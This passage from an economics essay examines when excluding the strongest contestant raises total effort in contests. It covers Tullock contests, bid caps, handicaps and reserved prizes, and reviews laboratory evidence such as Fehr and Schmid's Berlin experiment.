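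Their objection does not affect the theorem about the all-pay auction, because its proof does not assume that inequality generally discourages effort. It does weaken the argument that an organiser should remove the leader simply to make the contest more even, because removal also takes away a strong contestant's effort. In the lottery with 51, 16 and 15, removing the leader leaves two almost equal contestants, but total effort falls by 42 percent.

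### Between the lottery and the all-pay auction

Removing the leader lowers total effort at r = 1 and can raise it when r is very large, so in the main example the effect must change sign somewhere in between. One reason is that small efforts stop being worthwhile once r exceeds 1. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes how a contestant adjusts its effort smoothly as its rivals change theirs if r is at most 1, but if r is higher, drops out abruptly once their efforts pass a threshold. At r = 1.5, for example, its effort falls from a third of its valuation straight to zero.

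With valuations of 51, 16 and 15 and r = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always puts in 8.47. The second contestant puts in 5.33 half the time and nothing otherwise. When it takes part, it wins one time in three, for an expected prize worth 5.33, so it breaks even. The third contestant values the prize less and would lose money on any effort, so it stays out. Expected total effort is 11.12. If the organiser removes the leader, the other two put in 5.99 and 5.61 every time, for a total of 11.60. Removal raises the total by only 4 percent and lowers the highest effort from 8.47 to 5.99.

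The table repeats this calculation for other values of r.

| Decisiveness r | Total with the leader | Total without the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.44 | 7.74 |
| 1.25 | 12.74 | 9.67 |
| 1.5 | 11.12 | 11.60 |
| 1.75 | 10.62 | 13.52 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 14.53 |

The two totals cross at an r of about 1.46, and by r = 2 they equal the all-pay figures. Whether excluding the strongest contestant raises total effort can therefore change within a fairly narrow range of r, which is a reason to check how decisive any model of an AI race assumes the contest to be.

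Greater decisiveness (a higher r) raises effort between close rivals but eventually lowers it when one contestant dominates. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, prove that for two unequal contestants some value of r below 2 always produces more total effort than the all-pay auction. For contestants at 51 and 16, total effort peaks at 12.88 when r is about 1.24, compared with 10.51 in the all-pay auction. Above that r, the underdog sometimes stays out and the favourite reduces its effort. For contestants at 16 and 15, the total keeps rising until r reaches about 1.89. An organiser who can adjust r can therefore get more effort from an unequal pair without excluding anyone.

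The table shows a reversal for one set of valuations but does not prove a general rule. There are also other equilibria. For example, at r = 1.5 the third contestant can replace the second as the leader's occasional rival while the second stays out, and total effort with the leader is then 10.27. Removing the leader still raises total effort, but the size of the gain depends on which equilibrium the contestants play.

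More general results exist for high values of r. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) shows that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists under a broad class of rules for contests between two or more contestants, whose valuations may differ. Their earlier working paper, *All-Pay Auction Equilibria in Contests* (2007), gives conditions for an equilibrium with properties similar to those of the all-pay auction, without restricting the number of contestants or their valuations. Epstein and colleagues explain that the Tullock contest has such an equilibrium for every r above 2. If contestants play it both before and after the removal, the exclusion condition from the all-pay auction applies unchanged. But Alcalde and Dahm describe this as only a partial robustness result, and it leaves open whether contestants might play a different equilibrium with a different total effort.

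In *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (2015, final version 2017), Ewerhart addresses that gap by giving conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest with a little randomness yields the same payoffs and total effort as the all-pay auction. An earlier abstract gives the Tullock contest with a high r as an example and limits the equivalence to "sufficiently generic" valuations, which excludes special cases such as ties. Where the conditions hold both before and after the strongest contestant is removed, the exclusion principle does not require the highest bidder to be certain of winning.

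There appears to be no published theorem on when removing the leader raises total effort in Tullock contests with three or more unequal contestants and an r between 1 and 2, although one may exist. Nti and Epstein and colleagues consider only two players, Fang's theorem covers r = 1, and the results of Alcalde and Dahm and of Ewerhart on matching the all-pay auction need a more decisive contest. Ewerhart also derives how much of the prize contestants dissipate in Tullock contests at intermediate values of r, but not what happens when an organiser drops one of them. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, analyse many unequal players at several levels of randomness, but in their contest the chance of winning depends on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio, and at intermediate levels of randomness at most one player is active.

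## Restricting the leader instead of removing it, and other changes to the rules

Handicapping the leader can raise total effort more than removing it does. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 51, 16 and 15, removing the leader raises the total from 10.51 to 14.53. Raising the leader's cost of effort until its effective valuation falls from 51 to 16 increases the total to 16 instead.

### A leader that slows down but stays in

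The table applies the formulas from the proof as the leader's valuation falls step by step and its rivals' valuations stay at 16 and 15.

| Leader's valuation | Leader's effort | Rivals' effort | Total effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 8.00 | 2.51 | 10.51 | 8.84 |
| 30 | 8.00 | 4.27 | 12.27 | 9.42 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 14.40 | 10.13 |
| 17 | 8.00 | 7.53 | 15.53 | 10.51 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 | 10.67 |
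| 15.5 | 7.51 | 7.75 | 15.26 | 10.25 |
| below 15 | 0.00 | 14.53 | 14.53 | 9.84 |

Between 51 and 16, all of the increase comes from the second contestant, who stays out less often as the gap closes. The leader's average effort stays at 8, but the cost of that effort rises. If everyone values the prize equally, that cost rises from 16 percent of the prize to 50 percent by the time the leader is level with the second contestant.

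If the former leader's valuation is below 16, it is the underdog, and total effort falls as its valuation falls. Below 15 it drops out, which has the same effect as removing it. For an organiser who wants effort, lowering the leader's valuation too little is a worse mistake than lowering it too much, because total effort stays below what removing the leader would produce until that valuation is under about 19.6.

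Total effort, the highest individual effort and the resource cost (100 percent of the prize against 94) are all higher when the leader is reduced to 16 than when the leader is removed. Only the remaining contestants' effort is higher after removal, at 14.53 against 8. Reducing the leader can also raise total effort where removal would lower it. With valuations of 100, 50 and 25, removal cuts the total from 37.5 to 18.75, but reducing the leader to 50 raises it to 50.

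In a lottery, lowering any active contestant's valuation, including the leader's, always reduces total effort in equilibrium. Cutting the leader's valuation from 51 to 16 reduces the total from 13.44 to 10.43, while removing the leader reduces it to 7.74.

### Reserving part of the prize

An organiser can also weaken the leader by making it ineligible for part of the prize. The Man Booker Prize was once open only to novelists from Britain, Ireland, the Commonwealth and Zimbabwe, who also competed with novelists everywhere for readers and recognition. *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions* (Dahm, 2018) treats it as an example of a targeted prize, which only weaker contestants can win.

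The model has one strong contestant and two equally weak ones. The organiser divides a fixed budget into an open prize for the contestant with the highest effort and a reserved prize for the weak contestant with the higher effort. Each contestant chooses its effort once, so a weak contestant can win both prizes with the same effort.

Suppose the whole budget is worth 51 to the strong contestant and 16 to each of the others. If the organiser reserves a share β, the most that the leader would put in falls from 51 to 51(1 − β). The weak contestants can still win everything, so they would still go up to 16. The two limits are equal when

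β = (v1 − v2)/v1 = (51 − 16)/51 = 0.69

This critical share equals the relative gap in ability. If the organiser reserves more than this, the leader stays out and the other two bid exactly as they would if it had been barred, for an expected total of 16. Dahm points out that this excludes the leader without a formal ban, which might be illegal or unethical. A small gap needs only a small reserved prize, so when the gap is one sixth, reserving a fifth of the budget is enough.

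Partial exclusion does better than this. At exactly the critical share there are many equilibria, and the probability that the leader stays out can be anything from 0 to 1. In all of them the three contestants earn nothing on average, so the cost of their efforts must add up to the whole budget. One unit of effort costs the leader 1/51 of the budget and costs a rival 1/16. Each unit that the leader contributes therefore displaces only 0.31 units of its rivals' effort, which leaves a net gain of 0.69. Rearranging Dahm's zero-payoff result in this way gives

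total effort = 16 + 0.69 × (the leader's expected effort)

If the leader always takes part, its average effort is 11.5 and its rivals' combined effort is 12.4, according to Dahm's formulas. The total is 23.9, compared with 16 under full exclusion and at most 10.51 with no reserved prize. The organiser can't choose which equilibrium the contestants play at the critical share, but reserving slightly less leaves a single equilibrium with almost the same total.

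Reserved prizes also change which contestants are worth keeping. In the ordinary all-pay auction, the best short list is two contestants ranked next to each other. With reserved prizes, the organiser can drop the second strongest contestant and keep the strongest. Suppose a contestant with a valuation of 17 joins and, like the leader, whose valuation is 51, may compete only for the open prize. With 69 percent of the budget reserved, the newcomer would put in at most 5.3 and stays out, while the leader can stay in.

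The effect is much weaker in a Tullock contest. Dahm and Esteve-González (2018), in *Affirmative Action Through Extra Prizes*, divide the budget in the same way but award each part by lottery. They find a reserved prize raises total effort only if the weaker group is moderately disadvantaged. With two strong and two weak contestants, the weak must be between a third and four fifths as able as the strong. If they are weaker than that, they can't make up for the effort the strong contestants withdraw when their prize shrinks. If they are nearly as able as the strong, the contest is already close, so levelling it further adds little effort.

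With one strong and two equally weak contestants, there is no lower limit, and the weak contestants need only be less than two thirds as able as the strong one. Contestants with abilities of 51, 16 and 16 meet that condition. By the formula in Dahm and Esteve-González, the best reserved share is about 21 percent, which raises total effort from 13.8 to 14.9. Excluding the leader would reduce it to 8.

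### A cap on everyone's bids

A rule that treats all contestants alike can also take away the leader's advantage. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale study an all-pay auction between two lobbyists with a cap on what each may spend. If the lobbyists value the prize at 51 and 16 and there is no cap, the leader wins 84 percent of the time and total effort is 10.51.

Suppose the cap is 7.9. If both lobbyists bid the maximum, they tie and each wins half the time. An even chance is worth 8 to the weaker lobbyist, which is more than the bid costs, and any lower bid would certainly lose. The leader would like to bid slightly more but can't. Both therefore bid 7.9 every time, and the total is 15.8. The cap raises total effort by half, but it lowers the expected highest effort from 8.84 to 7.9 and the leader's expected net gain from 35 to 17.6.

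A cap of 9 leaves the total at 10.51. If both lobbyists always bid the maximum, the weaker one would now pay more than an even chance of winning is worth, so both go back to randomising. Each bids either exactly 9 or some amount up to 2, and their average bids are the same as with no cap.

Che and Gale also describe an equilibrium for more than two contestants. If a third contestant values the prize at 15, a three-way tie is worth 5 to it, so it enters once the cap is below 5. As the cap tightens from 8 to 5, total effort falls from 16 to 10. Total effort then jumps to 15 when the third contestant enters, and stays above the uncapped total until the cap falls to about 3.5. Someone who wants to reduce total spending could easily choose a cap that increases it. Che and Gale suggest that limiting each firm's research and development spending could likewise raise total spending and make an innovation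 arrive sooner.

Spending on American congressional races doubled after Congress limited campaign contributions in the 1970s. Che and Gale call this consistent with their prediction but not definitive, because other things changed in those years and donors could get around the limits indirectly.

The result also depends on how rigid the cap is. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, considers a soft cap, which contestants may exceed at a steeply rising cost. He argues that a soft cap just below the second contestant's limit would take nearly all of the leader's gain. His revenue formula supports this if the steep charge replaces the ordinary cost of a bid. If the charge is added to that cost, as a fine would be, the best soft cap in the example is near 12 and raises the total only from 10.51 to about 11.9.

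In a two-person lottery, a cap does not have this perverse effect. Without a cap, contestants who value the prize at 51 and 16 put in 9.27 and 2.91. A cap of 7 holds the leader to 7, and the second contestant's best reply is 3.58, so the total falls from 12.18 to 10.58. When a cap of m binds only the leader, the second contestant's best reply brings the total to √(16m), which falls as the cap tightens. Once the cap binds both contestants, the total is 2m, which also falls as the cap tightens.

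### An organiser with better tools

These alternatives lead to the main objection to the exclusion principle, which is that an organiser with enough control over the rules would never bar the strongest contestant. The leader is willing to spend up to 51, and an organiser who bars it gives up money that a better-designed rule would collect.

Gale and Stegeman propose that the leader should win only if it beats every other bid by a set margin. Otherwise the prize goes to the highest of the other bidders. With valuations of 51 and 16, the margin can be anything up to 35. The leader responds by adding the margin to every bid it would have made under the ordinary rule, and its rival's bids don't change. Each contestant's chance of winning is therefore the same as before, and the organiser collects the margin as well:

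total effort = 10.51 + 35 = 45.51

This is the limit as the margin approaches 35, where the leader has almost nothing left to gain by competing. Under this rule the organiser never benefits from excluding the strongest contestant but may benefit from excluding the second-strongest. If three contestants value the prize at 51, 16 and 15, excluding the second allows a margin of almost 36 and raises the total slightly, to 45.71. Against a rival who didn't want the prize, the leader would pay nearly its full 51. Gale and Stegeman concede that this arrangement would look like a bribe, since only one person pays and always wins.

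The organiser can also count the leader's bids at a discount. In *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2014) let the organiser favour particular contestants, and they calculate which bias produces the most effort. They conclude that the exclusion principle becomes obsolete when the organiser uses that bias.

To see why, suppose each unit of the leader's effort counts as only 16/51 of a unit, so that it has to put in 51 to match a rival's 16. This makes the two contestants equally matched. The leader is equally likely to put in any amount up to 51, and its rival any amount up to 16, so the expected total is 25.5 + 8 = 33.5. Removing the leader and applying the same kind of discount to the other two would yield only 15.5.

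This discount is the same handicap as the higher cost that reduced the leader to 16, but the total is in different units. The leader's 25.5 units of effort count as 8, so the effort that counts towards winning is still 16. Handicapping the leader therefore raises total effort to 33.5 if one measures all the effort the leader puts in, but to 16 if one measures only the effort that counts towards winning.

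Franke and colleagues also find that the all-pay auction with its best bias always produces more effort than the lottery with its best bias. For contestants at 51 and 16, the lottery produces at most 16.75, exactly half as much as the auction.

The simplest tool is a minimum bid. Suppose the contestants value the prize at 51, 16 and 15. If the organiser ignores bids below 50, only the leader will bid, and it will pay 50. *Reserve prices in all-pay auctions with complete information* (Bertoletti, 2016) shows that a version of the exclusion principle still holds with a minimum bid but fails if the minimum is high enough. In this example, removing the leader raises the total only if the minimum is below about 14.4. A minimum of 10 raises the total to 12.65 with the leader present and to 14.74 without it. With a minimum of 15, the totals are 15.33 and 15.00.

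The table compares these rules for the main example.

| Rule | Leader's effort | Rivals' effort | Total effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid wins | 8.00 | 2.51 | 10.51 | 8.84 |
| Same rule, leader removed | none | 14.53 | 14.53 | 9.84 |
| No bid above 7.9 | 7.90 | 7.90 | 15.80 | 7.90 |
| Leader's effort counts at 16/51 | 25.50 | 8.00 | 33.50 | 26.34 |
| Leader must win by almost 35 | 43.00 | 2.51 | 45.51 | 43.00 |
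| No bid below 50 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

The last three rules raise the total mostly by making the leader work harder, whereas removal raises it by making everyone else work harder.

This objection seriously weakens the exclusion principle as an explanation of why politicians draw up short lists. A politician who can choose the finalists can probably also make it known that small contributions won't count. Bertoletti (2006), in *On the reserve price in all-pay auctions with complete information*, concludes that the principle seems to depend on the seller having little bargaining power.

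A race, however, may have no seller to set the rules. Nobody in a patent race or an arms race can announce that the front-runner must win by a margin, or that its progress will count for less than a third. The leader may drop out for reasons of its own, or because a government stops it, without anyone intending to increase effort. The theorem then predicts how the others will respond, and better rules that nobody can impose don't weaken that prediction. Some of the milder restrictions don't need an organiser either. For example, a tax or a shortage that affects only the front-runner would slow it in the way described at the start of this section.

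### When strengths are uncertain

The results so far assume that the organiser and the contestants know every valuation. *Banning bidders from all-pay auctions* (Menicucci, 2006) considers a seller who can't observe the valuations, although the bidders know them. All the bidders look alike to this seller, yet under some kinds of slight uncertainty the seller earns more on average by picking two at random and banning the rest.

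A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each bidder values the prize at 10 with probability 98 percent and at 50 otherwise. If all of them value it at 10, the expected total is 10, regardless of their number. A single bidder at 50 discourages the others, and the total falls to 6 or slightly less. Such a bidder is more likely among three bidders than among two, so the seller expects 9.86 from two bidders but at most 9.82 from three. The gain from excluding the third bidder is tiny and depends on rare bidders who are far stronger than the rest. Bertoletti (2008), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, proves that no such gain can arise when valuations follow a distribution with a monotonic hazard rate, a standard condition that rules out isolated clusters like the one at 50.

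Contestants may also be unsure of each other's strength. Dimitri (2012), in *On the "Exclusion Principle" in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, finds that in the simplest auction of this kind, an organiser who wants the highest total effort shouldn't exclude anyone, but one who cares about the highest individual effort may want to exclude some contestants. When valuations are known, by contrast, removing the leader raises total effort more readily than it raises the highest individual effort.

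Gale and Stegeman reach a similar view with a different argument. They note that a seller does best to admit as many buyers as possible when the buyers look alike in advance and their valuations are independent. If some buyers look stronger than others, the seller may gain by putting some of them at a disadvantage, but not by excluding them. The discouragement behind the exclusion principle therefore arises only when rivals can tell that the leader is far ahead.

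### Rising costs and the role of luck

The proof assumed that each unit of effort costs as much as the one before. Vartiainen examines costs that rise with the square of effort, so that the tenth unit costs far more than the first. With equally strong contestants, total effort then grows with their number instead of staying the same, so removing one reduces it. If each would exert at most 1 unit of effort to be certain of winning, the average total is 1.33 with two contestants and 1.50 with three, and it approaches 2 as the field grows.

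That case has no leader, so it doesn't test the exclusion principle. Vartiainen's formula for two unequal contestants does allow a test. With quadratic costs and v1 > v2, it gives

total effort = (2/3) · v2 · (1 + (v2/v1)²)

A third, weaker contestant would still lose money on any bid. For valuations of 51, 16 and 15, total effort is 11.7 with the leader and 18.8 without it, so removal now raises it by 60 percent, compared with 38 percent when unit costs are constant. But the two remaining contestants must be more evenly matched. Removal can raise total effort only if the third contestant is at least 68 percent as strong as the second, up from 62 percent, no matter how dominant the leader is.

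Luck can reverse the principle. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) models a contest in which the best performance wins, but effort affects performance only by raising the chance that it comes from a good distribution instead of a bad one. For example, a firm that searches harder is more likely to find a good subcontractor.

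When only two contestants remain in this model, neither one's best effort depends on what the other does, so a strong contestant has no reason to relax against a weak rival and a weak one has no reason to give up. In any pair, the contestant who values the prize more works harder. Therefore, if excluding someone from a field of three raises total effort, the one to exclude is the weakest.

Kirkegaard compares the two models using valuations of 120, 9 and 6. In the all-pay auction, removing the contestant with the valuation of 120 raises total effort from 4.84 to 5. In the other model, removing the contestant with the valuation of 6 raises total effort from 0.67 to 0.83. Performance there is mostly random, so the weakest contestant often wins with almost no effort, which discourages the other two. More effort does not necessarily produce better results in this example, because removing a contestant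 also removes whatever it would have achieved by luck.

### Barring contestants for a while

Some organisers temporarily bar contestants who lose, rather than the strongest. Some consulting firms don't let rejected applicants reapply for a certain period. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024) models researchers who can apply for a grant every year unless they were rejected the year before.

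The ban is meant to improve the quality of applications. Reviewers make mistakes, so when grants are large, even a researcher with a poor idea has reason to apply. The ban discourages this, because a rejected researcher also loses the chance to apply the following year. But it also reduces competition among the researchers who are still eligible, which may tempt them to submit weaker ideas. Azrieli proves that the deterrent effect is stronger when the grant is valuable enough. Very long bans don't improve quality, because so few researchers are eligible that nearly all of them apply and win.

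In the main model, the researchers are all alike, and only the quality of their ideas varies from year to year. There is no permanent leader to remove, and nobody chooses how hard to work. In an extension, some researchers have better ideas on average, and they are choosier about when to apply. The ban therefore makes the strongest contestants hold back more than the others, although it doesn't single them out.

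## Laboratory tests

In Fehr and Schmid's experiment with students in Berlin, removing the strongest bidder did not raise total effort. Total bids averaged 18.0 with the strongest bidder present and 15.9 without, whereas the theory predicted a rise from 11.5 to 14.5. The weaker bidders responded to the removal much as predicted, but the strongest bidders had bid 1.7 to 1.9 times the predicted amount.

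### How the experiment worked

The 144 students each took part in 50 rounds of an all-pay auction with three bidders. The computer assigned the valuations at random in every round, so each student was sometimes the strongest bidder and sometimes one of the weaker two. The weaker bidders' valuations were always 16 and 15, while the strongest bidder's was 30 in some sessions and 51 in others.

The computer barred the strongest bidder in about half the rounds, also chosen at random. Before bidding, everyone knew all three valuations and whether the strongest bidder was taking part. Afterwards they saw the winning bid. Students bid only against members of their own fixed group of six, in changing sets of three. This gave Fehr and Schmid 24 independent groups to compare, 14 in which the strongest bidder's valuation was 30 and 10 in which it was 51.

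Ten of the 50 rounds, drawn at random, counted towards a student's pay, and ten points were worth one euro. Each student received 10 euros at the start to cover losses. Students had to pass a test on the rules before bidding, and they earned about 15 euros on average for 90 minutes.

### Survivors bid more, but not enough

The table compares the predictions with the observed averages. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is the value with the strongest bidder included and the second is the value with that bidder excluded.

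| Outcome | Leader at 30: predicted | Leader at 30: observed | Leader at 51: predicted | Leader at 51: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's bid | 8.00 | 13.74 | 8.00 | 15.07 |
| Survivors' effort | 4.27 to 14.53 | 4.07 to 16.88 | 2.51 to 14.53 | 3.24 to 14.54 |
| Total effort | 12.27 to 14.53 | 17.81 to 16.88 | 10.51 to 14.53 | 18.30 to 14.54 |
| Resource cost | 53% to 94% | 72% to 108% | 31% to 94% | 50% to 93% |

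After the strongest bidder was removed, the two remaining bidders at least quadrupled their combined effort, but total effort still fell. In the sessions with a leader at 30, they added 12.8 points, less than the 13.7 lost with the leader. In the sessions with a leader at 51, they added 11.3 points, compared with 15.1 lost.

Removing the leader lowered total effort by a statistically significant amount when the leader's valuation was 51, but not when it was 30. This is little evidence that removing a more dominant leader reduces the total more, because most of the difference between the treatments comes from the rounds without the leader. With the leader present, total effort was almost the same in both treatments, at 18.3 with the leader at 51 and 17.8 with the leader at 30. Without the leader, the totals were 14.5 and 16.9. The theory doesn't explain this gap, since both groups of students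 were then playing the same game, with valuations of 16 and 15. It may be due to chance, or to a habit carried over from the rounds with three bidders.

The resource costs are a new calculation from the average bids that treats differences in valuation as differences in the cost of effort. On this assumption, removing the strongest contestant raised the resource cost in both treatments, even though total effort did not rise. However, the students actually differed in what they could win, and they might have bid differently if told that their costs differed.

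Fehr and Schmid do not report the average highest bid, but excluding a leader at 51 must have lowered it, although the theory predicted a small rise. The average was at least 15.1 with the leader present, because the leader's own bid averaged that much, and at most 14.5 without the leader, because the remaining contestants' bids together averaged that much.

The leader clearly discouraged the weaker bidders, though not quite as predicted. In theory, the bidder at 16 should have stayed out of 47 percent of the rounds against a leader at 30 and 69 percent against a leader at 51. The bidder actually stayed out of 72 and 68 percent, so a much stronger leader did not keep the second bidder out more often. The bidder at 15 should never have taken part while the leader was present, but did so in almost a quarter of the rounds. Both weaker bidders lost about one point a round on average.

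### The safe bid

Strong bidders raised the total mainly by bidding 16 or more, which a sensible rival would never outbid. They did so in 63 percent of rounds with a valuation of 30 and in 74 percent with a valuation of 51. Most of these bids were above 16, usually by no more than a point. Their lower bids were spread almost evenly between 0 and 16, as the theory predicts.

This departure is tempting because, if rivals follow the equilibrium, every bid up to 16 earns the leader the same average payoff, but always bidding 16 makes that payoff certain.

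If the leader always bids safely, at v2 or more, total effort is at least v2. The predicted total after removal is below v2 whenever the two remaining bidders have unequal valuations, so excluding such a leader can never raise total effort. Safe bidding in only some rounds can also cancel the predicted gain. If the weaker bidders behave as the theory predicts, and the leader bids 16 in some rounds and follows the equilibrium in the rest, exclusion stops raising total effort once safe bids make up about 28 percent of the leader's bids when the leader's valuation is 30, or about half when it is 51.

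In practice, students earned less from safe bids than from lower ones. Strong bidders who valued the prize at 30 earned 11.0 points from safe bids and 14.9 from lower ones. Those who valued it at 51 earned 30.4 and 35.9. Part of the difference came from bidding more than necessary. The rest came from rivals who bid more than the prize was worth to them, as the bidder who valued it at 16 did in about a sixth of the rounds they entered. Safe bids lost about 6 percent of the time, and each loss took away many points.

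Fehr and Schmid also asked what would have happened if the strongest bidder had followed the theory. They combined the weaker students' actual bids with a bid of 8 for the leader. Excluding the leader would then have raised the total from 12.1 to the observed 16.9 in one treatment, and from 11.3 to the observed 14.5 in the other. This traces the failure to the strongest bidder's behaviour, but it is not quite a prediction, because the weaker students were bidding against opponents who usually bid 16 or more. They might well have bid more against a leader who bid 8 on average, which would have narrowed the gap.

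### Why strong bidders play it safe

Fehr and Schmid favour regret as the explanation for why safe bids were more common at a valuation of 51 than at 30. A leader who bids 9 and loses knows that a bid of 16 would have secured a profit of 35 at a valuation of 51, but only 14 at a valuation of 30. The rounds without the leader fit this account. The bidder with a valuation of 16 was then the favourite, but could secure a profit of only 1 point and made safe bids 21 to 26 percent of the time.

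Loss aversion, in which people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, could explain some of the safe bids. It does not explain the difference between the treatments, because a bidder who loses with a bid of 9 is 9 points down whatever the prize was worth. A model of limited reasoning, in which the strongest bidder assumes that the others bid at random and responds with a bid of 16, does not explain the difference either, because this behaviour would be equally common at 30 and at 51. Students who avoided risk in a separate lottery task were slightly more likely to play safe, but not significantly so.

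Students were also more likely to make a safe bid if they had just seen a high winning bid or had earned less so far. Those who had bid high as weak bidders in the first 20 rounds were more likely to make safe bids later as strong bidders, perhaps because they expected others to bid as they had.

Fehr and Schmid changed their preferred explanation between versions of the paper. In 2014 they suggested that strong bidders feared regretting a low bid. In the abstract of the 2018 journal article, they wrote only that strong bidders gave up profit to minimise the chance of losing, without committing to a motive. Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta (2012) found some independent evidence for regret in *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*. Telling losers the winning bid led to more aggressive bidding and fewer dropouts. But bidders also bid too much when losers did not learn the winning bid, so regret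 about the winner's bid cannot be the whole cause.

### When the valuations changed every round

Because the result might depend on the two sets of valuations used, Fehr and Schmid ran further sessions with 72 other students, who faced new valuations in each round. The two lower valuations were between 11 and 20, and the highest was between 15 and 55. Given these valuations, exclusion should have raised total effort in one treatment and lowered it in the other.

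| Treatment | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion should pay | 11.72 to 14.27 | 18.48 to 14.02 |
| Exclusion should not pay | 14.60 to 11.43 | 21.55 to 13.63 |

Removing the strongest bidder lowered the total in both treatments. The theory was right about how the treatments compared, since the total fell by 4.5 points where the theory predicted a rise and by 7.9 where it did not. Strong bidders again made safe bids 64 percent of the time. Replacing their bids with the theoretical ones reduces the total with the strongest bidder present to 12.8, below the 14.0 without that bidder, but this time the difference is not statistically significant.

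Fehr and Schmid state in a footnote that exclusion failed to raise total bids in about 80 percent of cases. In their appendix, however, about 80 percent is the share of three-bidder rounds in which total bids exceeded the prediction. Each round was played either with the strongest bidder or without, so a single round cannot show whether exclusion would have raised total bids, and the averages in the table are better evidence.

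In these sessions, a bigger advantage for the strongest bidder was weakly correlated with more overbidding (0.17). Fehr and Schmid therefore suggest that exclusion may be profitable when the strongest bidder is not too strong, whereas in theory the case for exclusion grows with that bidder's advantage.

### Do favourites overbid in other experiments?

The case against exclusion depends on how much favourites overbid, and other laboratories have sometimes found less overbidding. Given the rivals' observed bids, excluding the favourite would have raised total effort in Berlin if the favourite's average bid had been below 12.8 at a valuation of 30, or below 11.3 at 51. These limits are 60 and 41 percent above the theoretical bid of 8.

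In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran two-bidder all-pay auctions with 240 participants in Bonn. One bidder valued the prize at 180 and the other at 60. When the limit on bids was too high to matter, the stronger bidders bid an average of 33.3 in the later rounds, only 11 percent above the predicted 30. Their bids again bunched around the rival's valuation, but not often enough to raise the average much. If Fehr and Schmid's leaders had overbid by 11 percent, they would have bid 8.9, and removing them would have raised the total.

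The experiments differ in ways that could matter. In Bonn, the favourite had one rival instead of two and kept the role for 20 rounds in a row. The favourite also had little reason to settle on a particular bid, because many bids earned nearly the same amount. Against the weaker participants' actual bids, the best choice was 42.1, which earned 124.7 on average, but anything from 10.1 to 68.8 earned at least 110. Small differences in habit or design can therefore change the average bid a lot without reducing the bidder's earnings much.

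An earlier experiment, Davis and Reilly's *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?* (1998), added a buyer who bids to stop the others from capturing a profit at the buyer's expense, like the consumer group that lobbies against a monopoly. As the theory predicted, adding the buyer reduced the social cost of the contest. But that cost stayed above the predicted level, and buyers departed from their predicted bids more than anyone else. Fehr and Schmid regard this as the same overbidding by the strongest contestants that they found.

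### Capping bids instead of removing the leader

The Bonn experiment tested another way of helping the weaker side. Che and Gale showed that a strict cap on bids should make a weak bidder bid the full amount allowed. With a cap of 29, both participants should have bid 29 every time, which would have raised the total from 40 to 58.

The weaker bidders raised their bids from 12.4 to 20.2, but the stronger ones cut theirs from 33.3 to 25.2, so the total barely changed, from 45.7 to 45.4. The weaker bidders still bid nothing in 22 percent of rounds, although bidding the cap would have earned them a small profit. The total is also unusually likely to fall short of the prediction, because nobody can bid more than the cap and every mistake therefore lowers the total.

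The theory predicted that a milder cap of 53, with ties usually going to the weaker bidder, would double the total to about 80, but the observed total was 51.9. With the same cap and ties settled by an even chance, the theory predicted no change from 40, and the observed total was 52.8. None of these observed totals differs significantly from the others. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that levelling the contest encourages the weaker side to bid more, but that the stronger side bids less, which offsets much of the gain. Removal in Berlin had a similar effect on the total because the stronger side no longer bid.

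### Discouragement before the contest begins

People may also respond to a strong rival by not entering. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, gave students at Purdue University five minutes to add up sets of two-digit numbers. Before each round, 69 students chose between 40 cents for every correct answer and a contest for 20 dollars against three earlier participants, whose previous scores they could see.

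When one of the three was a "superstar" with one of the highest scores, only 7 percent entered a winner-take-all contest. When the contest instead divided the 20 dollars in proportion to correct answers, 51 percent entered. Against weaker opponents, more than 90 percent entered each type of contest. A proportional prize gives a contestant the same average reward as a lottery with r = 1, so this pattern fits the theory that weaker contestants stay out of an all-pay auction but enter a lottery.

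Students who entered solved about as many problems on average in the winner-take-all contests as in the proportional ones, and their performance did not depend on their rivals' ability. The discouragement therefore affected only the decision to compete. Students solved 1,509 problems inside the proportional contests and 1,077 inside the winner-take-all ones, but piece-rate work made up most of the difference, bringing the totals to 2,580 and 2,517.

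This experiment cannot test the exclusion principle. The superstar's performance was a recording, so the strongest contestant could not relax when others stayed out or play safe when they entered. Students working against the clock may also be unable to adjust their effort much. In a later experiment, reported in *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018) did find the highest effort in contests that awarded the prize to the best performer, as their theory predicted.

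Fang predicts that removing the leader from a lottery contest always lowers total effort. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues list lottery experiments in which weaker players hold back against stronger ones. These results support half of the mechanism, but a direct test would run the same lottery with three unequal players and then without the strongest. If favourites overbid in lotteries too, removing them would reduce total effort by more than Fang's theorem implies.

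### Stakes, roles and known limits

A safe bid in Berlin reduced a strong bidder's average earnings by 3.9 points at a valuation of 30 and by 5.5 points at 51. Because only one round in five counted, these losses were worth about 8 and 11 cents, and the weaker bidders' average loss of one point was worth 2 cents. Students may not have cared enough to correct such mistakes. A company giving up 15 or 25 percent of a large profit would have more reason to look for a better strategy. But larger stakes also make losing more painful, so they could strengthen the wish to play safe.

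Practice might eventually bring bids closer to the theory. Safe bidding declined by about 0.3 percentage points a round, or 15 points over the session, though the trend is only weakly significant. The students also kept changing roles and spent two rounds in three as underdogs, whereas an established favourite has years in its role to learn how its rivals behave.

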